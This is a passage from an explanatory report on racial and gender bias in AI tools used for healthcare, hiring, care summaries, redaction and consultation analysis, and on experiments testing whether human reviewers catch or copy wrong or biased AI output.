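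| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients as a share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the tool predicted chronic conditions instead of total cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled. A count of conditions is still a proxy for illness, since patients who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

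The hospital's doctors could correct the scores when they decided whom to enrol in the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected enrolment, so these figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone, but they suggest that it offset little of the bias.

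After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationally and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial version of the tool that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group in October 2019, asking it to show that its Impact Pro tool was not discriminatory or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The researchers had found the same thing, but they objected to using cost to find sick people. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Optum, the UnitedHealth business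 behind the tool, called their conclusion "misleading" because health systems were supposed to combine the score with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures are evidence against relying on that other information to correct the score.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later paper, supports the diagnosis. It used a different statistical measure and found a significant difference between Black and White high-risk patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions.

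California's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) has built a tool with other labels for Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance for people on low incomes. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) describes ten models that predict medical crises, social risk, and failure to use recommended care. The last label is meant to identify people who look low-risk only because they get little treatment. DHCS tested the tool by race, ethnicity, language, age and sex, and it met the department's own standard in all but one subgroup of adults and one of children. However, only 23% of adults who went on to have one of the predicted outcomes were in the high-risk tier, partly because DHCS wanted that tier to hold no more than about 10% of members. As of July 2025, the department had not decided whether to formally adopt the tool.

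### Changing the name on a résumé

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested whether language models would rank the same résumé differently under another name. They used three embedding models, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, all derived from the open model Mistral-7B. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. An employer can use such a model to rank applicants by how closely their résumés match the job description.

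The researchers used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They added a first name associated with Black men, Black women, White men or White women to the top of each résumé, using 20 names for each group. The surname was always Williams, which Black and White Americans share in about equal numbers. For each job, they selected the top 10% of résumés and tested whether the groups appeared equally often. With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for each comparison.

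| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's names and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

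Black men did worst, which the separate figures for race and gender would not have shown. These percentages are shares of tests, not applicants, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a plain-language account of the study, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write that the models selected Black men's résumés "0% of the time" compared with White men's. In the original result, White men had a significant advantage in all 27 tests. Black men's résumés could still have reached the top 10%, but less often.

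The result for race also depends on which names the researchers chose. In the main analysis, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the make-up of the American population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names as rare as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. So the models were probably responding in part to how common a name was. The main analysis is closer to what real applicants would face, since names associated with a smaller group tend to be rarer, but it is weak evidence that the models respond to race itself.

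Removing names might not solve the problem, because a résumé contains other clues. Wilson and Caliskan cite research showing that words such as "cared" and "volunteered" are more common in women's résumés, while "repaired" and "competed" are more common in men's.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, set a simpler task for 14 chat models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model had to decide, yes or no, whether an applicant should get a phone interview. For about 6,000 real job postings, the researchers invented pairs of applicants who differed only in name, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted just the White applicant in 953 pairs and just the Black applicant in 443. The gap in its acceptance rates was therefore

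$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

In an earlier field experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer significant under a stricter correction for running many tests. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, whereas ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

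The newer models no longer penalise Black or female applicants on this task, but only some of them treat applicants equally, and Gao and colleagues count bias in either direction as a failure. The study included only one model from 2023, so it can't show how typical the old pattern was. It also doesn't show that embedding models have improved, because deciding yes or no on one applicant is a different task from ranking hundreds.

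A small average gap can hide many arbitrary decisions. Changing the applicant's name changed the decision of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. A test for bias measures only that gap, but rejecting a person because of a name is an error whichever group the average favors.

Comparing groups with each other can also miss an effect that all of them share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included versions of each résumé with no name. One model, which the study calls Gemini-fast, scored an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White person.

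Results can also depend on the wording of the job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models rate how interested men and women of different races would be in a job. Racial gaps were substantial when the advert used coded exclusionary language, while differences between men and women of the same race were at most 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. An auditor who tests only one style of advert could miss the racial gaps.

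### Swapping the gender in care records

Summaries are harder to compare than scores, because two summaries can differ in wording without differing in any way that matters. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, dealt with this by counting words and themes across many summaries. The summaries were based on real records that social workers wrote between 2010 and 2020, describing the needs of 617 older people receiving care from a London council.

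Rickman used a language model to write a version of each description with the gender swapped, then kept only the pairs whose sentences matched in length. The study left out records that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, and the other two models dated from 2019.

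Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women in words or themes. Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms in the men's summaries than in the women's. The word "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women.

Those averages are modest, but some individual differences could affect a decision about care. Gemma's summary of one man's record described him as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary of the female version of the same record described the woman as independent and able to maintain her personal care "despite her limitations". Another man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the summary of the female version mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

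Rickman also checked whether the models invented illnesses. In about 1.6 million opportunities to add one of 54 medical terms that was not in the record, the models did so 18 times. Gemma's differences therefore came mainly from leaving out or softening women's problems, which a line-by-line check would probably miss. The researcher can compare both versions, but a social worker sees only the woman's summary, where a phrase such as "health complications" is vague but not false.

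The programs used to measure bias in such audits need testing too. Rickman tried three programs that rate how positive a text is, and dropped one because it rated the male and female versions of the original records differently, before any model had summarised them.

The study tested small versions of the models on descriptions of up to 500 words from a single council, whereas a full care record can span decades. Rickman also cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia, so a model that does well on one kind of text may still show bias on another. No social worker used the summaries, so we don't know whether the differences would have changed anyone's care. Rickman expects a face-to-face assessment to correct some first impressions but thinks it optimistic to assume it would correct them all.

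*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 16 studies that tested for gender bias, and 15 of them found some. However, the models in those studies include older ones such as BERT and GPT-3.5, so the count is a poor guide to how current models behave.

### Names that redaction tools miss

An organisation may publish a name that its redaction tool misses. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested three off-the-shelf systems that find and mask personal information. They put names associated with different groups into template sentences from customer service to keep the surrounding text comparable. All three systems had significantly different error rates for different groups, and the highest were for names associated with Black people and with Asian and Pacific Islander people. An open-source system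 showed smaller disparities than the commercial ones.

Customer-service messages are simpler than medical notes or asylum files, so the gap may well be a different size in those records. But the result means an agency can't rely on a supplier's overall recall figure, because the miss rate may be much higher for a small group.

Overall recall may be much lower in practice than in published tests. *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities* (Chen, 2025) contrasts one system's reported recall of 98% on prepared datasets with the 67% found in a study of automated tools in real clinical settings. These figures come from different tools and documents, so they don't show how much any single tool's performance drops in real use. Chen attributes the gap to the fact that prepared datasets define in advance what counts as sensitive, while in real files this is often ambiguous and depends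 on context.

The practical difference is very large, because one missed detail can identify someone. Suppose a document contains ten identifying details and the tool has the same independent chance of finding each one. At 98% recall, the chance that it finds all ten is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 82\%$$

so about 18% of documents would still reveal something. At 67% recall, the chance of finding all ten is below 2%, and nearly every document would need a correction. Real misses probably cluster, since a tool that fails to recognise a name once may miss it throughout a file. In that case fewer documents would contain a miss, but those documents would contain more of them.

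Redacting every sensitive item would not make a document safe either. Chen cites a program called RedactBuster that uses only the surrounding text to identify the type of information redacted, such as a name or a place, with 98.5% accuracy.

### Scoring a tool against human analysts

Expert marking works well as a standard when experts agree on the answer, but they often disagree about what free text means. The UK Department for Transport found this when it tested a tool that sorts replies to public consultations into themes. These replies are usually less sensitive than medical or asylum records, but the task is similar to other review work. The department also checked whether the tool was less accurate for some groups of people.

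The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes two steps. Language models first list the themes in the replies, then decide which themes each reply mentions. In a blind test on 11 consultation questions, the department compared the output with the work of human analysts who had not seen it. The tool found about 75% of the analysts' themes. For matching themes to replies it scored 0.75 out of 1 on a measure called F₁, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the tool's matches that the analysts had also made:

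$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In its summary, the department reported "no evidence of systematic differences in accuracy" across the demographic groups it could observe. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports the opposite. The test could have missed a difference for groups with few replies. The department also acknowledged that a language model might do worse on replies in poor English or with a lot of slang.

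A score of 0.75 may understate how good the tool is, because human analysts don't fully agree with each other either. Where the department could make the comparison, the tool generally agreed with people at least as much as they agreed with one another. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result for another government tool, after 125 people reviewed 87,738 replies to a consultation on health and disability benefits.

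In live consultations, staff started from the tool's output and changed whatever they thought was wrong. Measured against their corrected versions, the tool found 90% of the themes and its F₁ score for matching was 0.93. The department treats both sets of results as evidence that the tool is accurate, and it made a formal check of the matching optional. The questions in the live consultations were different and may have been easier, and people may reasonably accept a theme they would not have thought of themselves. But staff may also have left some of the tool's mistakes in place, and each of these would have raised its score. To separate these explanations, the department would need to give the same replies to two groups of analysts and show only one group the tool's output.

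## Experiments on whether reviewers correct wrong or biased output

An experiment can show whether staff who leave a tool's output alone are right to do so, because the researcher knows the correct answer and controls what each person sees. In the usual design, everyone gets the same case and is randomly assigned to see correct advice, wrong advice, biased advice or none. If the experiment is large enough, the groups are otherwise alike on average, so any clear difference in their decisions comes from the advice.

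Researchers adapt this design to the question they are asking. To find out whether a tool turns right answers into wrong ones, they ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. To find out whether people treat an AI differently from a colleague, they keep the advice the same and change only its stated source.

A reviewer who lets an error through may not have noticed it, or may have noticed that the output differed from her own view and decided that the tool probably knew better. An organisation needs to know which happened before it tries to fix the problem, and some experiments distinguish the two much better than others.

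### Errors with the evidence on the same screen

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a task that resembles checking a summary against its source. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure above each table gave the company's emissions for a certain year and category, "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The rules for deciding were at the bottom of the screen. The researchers had written the figures themselves, without an AI, and planted the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

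The researchers scored the last seven tables, which contained four wrong figures. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused. They caught about 77% of errors when the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category, and only 31% when they had to apply the rules to see that the figure was wrong.

Someone who approved all seven figures would have been wrong about four of them, or 57%. The workers were wrong about roughly a third, so their checking helped, but mainly because the supposed AI was so bad. One of the three correct figures looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can count emissions from electricity in two ways, and 79% of workers rejected it. That table alone puts the average wrong-override rate for the three correct figures at 26% or more. Rearranging the earlier formula for when a check helps, and generously assuming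 that workers catch 82% of errors of every kind, gives

$$e > \frac{f}{c+f} = \frac{0.26}{0.82+0.26} \approx 24\%$$

So workers like these would reduce errors only if the tool was wrong at least a quarter of the time. This result depends heavily on one unusually hard table, which Beck and colleagues concede was a poor choice for people without specialist knowledge. But sensitive records also contain correct facts that look wrong to a non-specialist, such as a drug dose that would be high for most patients but is right for the patient taking it.

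Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers without the extra step, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. The result is relevant to Avola, the benefits tool whose users may have to justify a decision in writing only when they disagree with the tool. Extra work seems to discourage disagreement, and whether that does harm depends on how often the tool is right.

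Some workers could also win a bonus of 75 pence for being among the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures a worker saw were all correct or all incorrect. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been trying their best. That would fit the 31% catch rate for errors that depended on the rules, since a bonus doesn't help people recognise a mistake they don't understand.

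### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the error even easier to find. They showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The score should have been 8 in one version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the other, where only one was. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher a version and told them, also at random, that the proposed score came from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured its distance from the correct one, which they call the *grading fairness gap*.

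| Proposed score | Correct score | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

With the harsh score, the gap was 22% larger when the score supposedly came from an AI, after adjusting for the teachers' age, education, subject, location and usual leniency. The raw averages differ by about 14%. With the lenient score, the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. In a separate test on both groups together, the effect of the label did depend on whether the score was harsh or lenient.

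Whether the proposed score was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's mattered less than the headline suggests. A teacher who left the proposed 5 unchanged would have had a gap of 3. On average, teachers removed 54% of the harsh error when it came from a colleague and 47% when it came from an AI. They removed only 36% to 40% of the lenient error, regardless of its source. Every group left much of the error in place, although they only needed to count the correct answers. No group graded the exercise without a proposed score, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from the proposal and how much from the teachers' own approach to grading. Several teachers said they take a student's illness, learning difficulties or home life into account, which could explain some of the generous grades.

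In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the difference by saying that people read strictness in an AI "as competence". The teachers' ratings only partly support this. The teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both kinds of error, though the gap was smaller when the score was harsh. They gave the ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

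If the pattern holds outside schools, benefits staff would be slower to correct a tool when it is too strict, leaving more people without money they are owed. But this is speculation from one exercise per teacher in one country.

### Failing to notice and choosing to go along

The two tasks probably show different failures. In the emissions task, the catch rate fell from 82% to 31% when finding the error required knowledge of the rules, so most workers who missed those errors probably didn't recognise them. The teachers saw answers already marked right or wrong, and an AI label couldn't make those marks harder to see. The extra errors they left in place under that label are therefore more likely to come from deference, although some teachers may have trusted the AI enough not to count the marks.

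People can also know that a tool makes mistakes and still follow it. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples with the help of biased AI advice. Afterwards, 82% of those who had received no warning about errors said they had noticed some, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%. But this doesn't show that they noticed each error, and the researchers asked only at the end, when the question itself may have prompted people to say yes.

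### Hiring and lending with a fair or a discriminatory tool

Bias is a pattern across cases, so a reviewer who handles one case at a time may never see a recommendation that is clearly wrong.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what professionals do with AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment's three steps in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much of it to repay. These tasks gave each applicant a known score as a worker and as a borrower.

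The researchers then trained models to predict these scores. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, while the "generic" models also used gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In a final experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly assigned them a fair tool, a generic tool or no tool, and based their pay on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They warned people with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

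Professionals without a tool tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair tool, the preference for women disappeared, but bias by nationality did not decrease. With the generic tool, professionals discriminated against women and Italians, despite the warning and their freedom to disagree.

Yet the professionals hardly followed the advice. Even when the tool graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair and generic tools about equally. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is consistent with the discrimination they found, because advice that only weakly influences each decision but nearly always favours men can still reverse a modest preference for women over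 thousands of decisions. A low rate of agreement with a tool is therefore poor evidence that its bias isn't affecting decisions.

The 55% figure may understate how strongly people would respond to a clear recommendation. In their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) say they paired applicants whose overall grades differed by no more than two levels and left out pairs in which the tool rated one applicant far above the other.

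The professionals' own preferences also influenced their decisions, about equally with the fair tool, the generic tool and no tool. Before choosing, they had said which kinds of applicant they favoured, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Overriding the fair tool was therefore one way for their own bias to enter the decisions. Most would also have earned significantly more by following either tool every time, so human judgement made the results worse by the measure that determined their pay. However, the researchers had trained the models on the same applicants, so the tools probably judged them better than they would have judged new applicants.

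EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this only for people whose job is to pick good performers, because nobody asked or paid the professionals to look for discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they represented their employer's point of view and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool.

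### Copying a tool's racial preference

In another hiring experiment, people followed a biased tool much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people in the United States to choose three of five candidates for a job within four minutes. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men whose work histories other people had rated as about equally good. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could discard rounds in which the participant wasn't paying attention. Since participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, they had to favour one group.

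Each participant did one round without advice and then three with simulated AI recommendations. One round's recommendations treated the groups equally, another's had a moderate racial preference, and the third's included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the moderate preference, the researchers used rates from the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested on résumés, and they also tested the reverse preference. The results covered 528 people and 1,526 rounds after exclusions, which were partly due to an error in some of the early recommendations. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose both White candidates and only one of the others.

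| Candidates the tool recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Both White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Both non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants had no significant racial preference without the tool, but with it they mostly copied the tool's preference, whichever race it favoured. When the tool's preference was moderate, their choices favoured White candidates about as often as its recommendations did.

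The 90% figure is easy to misread as the share of White people among those selected. A participant who chose both White candidates still had to choose one of the others. For high-status jobs, each non-White candidate's chance of selection fell from about 75% without the tool to

$$0.90 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.10 \times 1 = 55\%$$

while each White candidate's chance rose from about 75% to 95%. That is still a very large gap between equally good candidates.

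These candidates were so similar that participants had little reason to disagree with the tool. If all four could do the job, it was sensible to use a recommendation to choose among them, and participants couldn't tell from a single round whether the tool favored White candidates or just those two. The experiment therefore shows that a tool's bias can pass through a human decision, but not that people ignore evidence that a recommendation is wrong. Such close cases do arise in hiring, though, where a recruiter may have several suitable applicants and little time.

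The recommendations influenced even participants who thought poorly of them. For high-status jobs, those who rated the advice as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when the tool recommended both non-White candidates than when they had no advice. An organisation that asks staff whether they trust a tool could therefore be wrongly reassured if they say no, because the tool may still influence them considerably. However, this analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the advice after making their choices.

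Some participants took an *implicit association test*, a timed sorting task, before choosing candidates. Someone who sorts faster when White faces and high-status words share a key supposedly associates the two. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first selected candidates who went against racial stereotypes up to 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. The increase came from choosing Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs and Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs. The effect of the order differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant, and participants' test scores didn't help predict their choices. These results are a reason to run a larger experiment, but they don't justify relying on the test as a safeguard.

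Wilson's participants followed the tool much more than the European professionals did. The professionals were paid by results and told how their tool worked, while Wilson's participants were recruited online and chose among nearly equal options under a time limit. The two experiments also measured agreement differently. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so neither 55% nor 90% is a general rate at which people follow AI.

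### Right answers that turn wrong

In the *Stuck on Suggestions* experiment, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI advice. At least two weeks later, they did so again with a working AI model's estimates on the screen. About half of the model's estimates were very accurate and the rest had substantial errors. In each session, the experts had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

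The AI improved the experts' estimates on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with the limit it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. They always worked alone first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average after they saw the AI's, but the result looks worse at the 25% level, which a sample needs for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert's estimate moved across that level to the same side as the AI's. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (7% of all assessments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. People sometimes change their estimates without advice, so the AI may not have caused all 67 switches.

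An expert could cross the line without fully accepting the AI's estimate. If *w* is the weight someone gives to advice, then

$$\text{final estimate} = (1-w) \times \text{own estimate} + w \times \text{AI's estimate}$$

The study estimated this weight at about 0.44. With that weight, an expert who first thought 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would arrive at about 29%. If 20% was right, this compromise puts the sample on the wrong side of the line, even though it looks reasonable. A reviewer who adjusts a risk score or a sentence length part of the way could make the same mistake.

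Experts went from right to wrong equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times each. In those cases, their final estimates were on average 27.8 points from the truth with the limit and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases, that difference could be chance. The evidence is stronger that experts gave the AI more weight when they were short of time, since that comparison used nearly all the assessments and was statistically significant. The ten-second countdown was also artificial, because the time pressure on pathologists usually comes from a long list of cases.

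### Who defers more

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Pathologists who had been more confident when working alone also relied on it less, though that result was borderline. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 young adults from nine countries who had been to university. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. They gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

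In the rounds where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the young adults 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the young adults, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to count every round in which the AI was right and the participant didn't switch, even if the participant already had the right answer. The young adults each played five of these easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of all rounds, which comes to about 1,580 rounds with advice.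 The percentages are based on 1,592 rounds, so the researchers can have removed few, if any, of the rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but their comparison can't establish this. The groups came from different countries, and the young adults took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice. The young adults got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to an answer. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

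The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser was reliable. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The young adults changed theirs about equally often in both cases. This experiment doesn't show the effect of time pressure, because every round had a limit of seven or ten seconds, and the harder rounds also hid parts of the aircraft.

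Being comfortable with AI does not seem to make people better at checking it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers with favourable views of AI missed more errors. Sceptical workers rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, and no clear effect on the others. The differences between these groups were uncertain, however. Cadets knew more about AI than the young adults and deferred to it less, but they were also better at identifying aircraft. Skill at the task may therefore matter more than familiarity with AI, although none of these experiments varied the two separately.

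### People and AI compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

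People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own.

The AI tools in these experiments are now out of date. Tools have improved greatly since 2023, so the AI is now more likely to outperform the person on many tasks. In this analysis, adding a person made results worse when the AI was the better of the two. But the average covers very different tasks, and it is little guide to cases in which the reviewer has information that the tool lacks, such as a caseworker who has met the family. It also measures accuracy without accounting for how much harm each mistake does.

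### Objections to the experiments

Most of the experiments with many participants used invented AI output. This gives researchers control, but it could exaggerate deference if the planted errors are more convincing than real ones. The pathologists used a working model that made its own mistakes, and they still changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of assessments. The European professionals also used trained models, so invented output can't explain the whole effect.

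A more serious problem is that the tools were wrong more often than any tool an organisation would knowingly buy. In the emissions task, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, and every score the teachers saw was wrong. The same people might well catch a smaller share of the errors in a more accurate tool.

The online workers in the emissions task and in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were paid little and may not have cared about the task. The teachers, pathologists, recruiters and bankers were all judging something close to their own work. Wrong or biased output still influenced them, although the teachers corrected much of the error and the recruiters and bankers mostly ignored the advice. Extra money didn't help the online workers, but a small chance of winning 75 pence is a weak test of whether incentives matter.

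Wilson and colleagues' experiment is limited because its candidates were equally qualified, so there was no right answer to find. The experiments with emissions figures, grades, aircraft and tumour cells don't have this limitation because their tasks had correct answers. The European applicants also had measured scores.

None of the participants in these experiments made decisions that could seriously harm anyone. Higher stakes might make a reviewer read more carefully, but they might also make her more afraid to contradict the tool, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a supervisor who expects blame for a bad override. None of the experiments compared high stakes with low ones, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

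Participants also had only brief exposure to the tools. The teachers graded one exercise, Wilson and colleagues' participants made four sets of choices, and the emissions workers checked ten tables. Someone who uses a tool daily for a year might learn where it fails, or might stop checking after hundreds of correct outputs. Learning where it fails requires feedback, and in interviews after the European experiment, the professionals complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's.

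## Experiments on ways to make checking work better

An organisation whose reviewers miss errors can show them the tool's answer at a different time, change the information shown with it, or change which cases they review. Researchers have tested some of these changes, mostly on members of the public, and a few made checking worse.

### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

A reviewer who sees the tool's answer first may adjust too little from it. If she has to commit to her own answer beforehand, she can compare the two. Doctors use similar devices, such as checklists and deliberate pauses before a diagnosis. Psychologists call such devices *cognitive forcing functions* because they make people think at the moment of decision.

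In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the simpler designs used for comparison, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, workers had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to see it.

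| Workers who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people using them still did much worse than people who saw no suggestion. Across all the meals, forcing made no clear difference. When the AI was correct, workers in the forcing designs got about 67% right, compared with about 72% in the simpler designs (both calculated from the table), so they may have rejected some good advice too. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than a 30-second wait.

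Users found the forcing designs more complex. In general, the less people liked and trusted a design, the better they did when the AI was wrong. An organisation that lets staff choose the most pleasant interface may therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors. The benefit of forcing was also uneven. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, workers who enjoy demanding thinking got both the ingredient and its replacement right 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. Among the others, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

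*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

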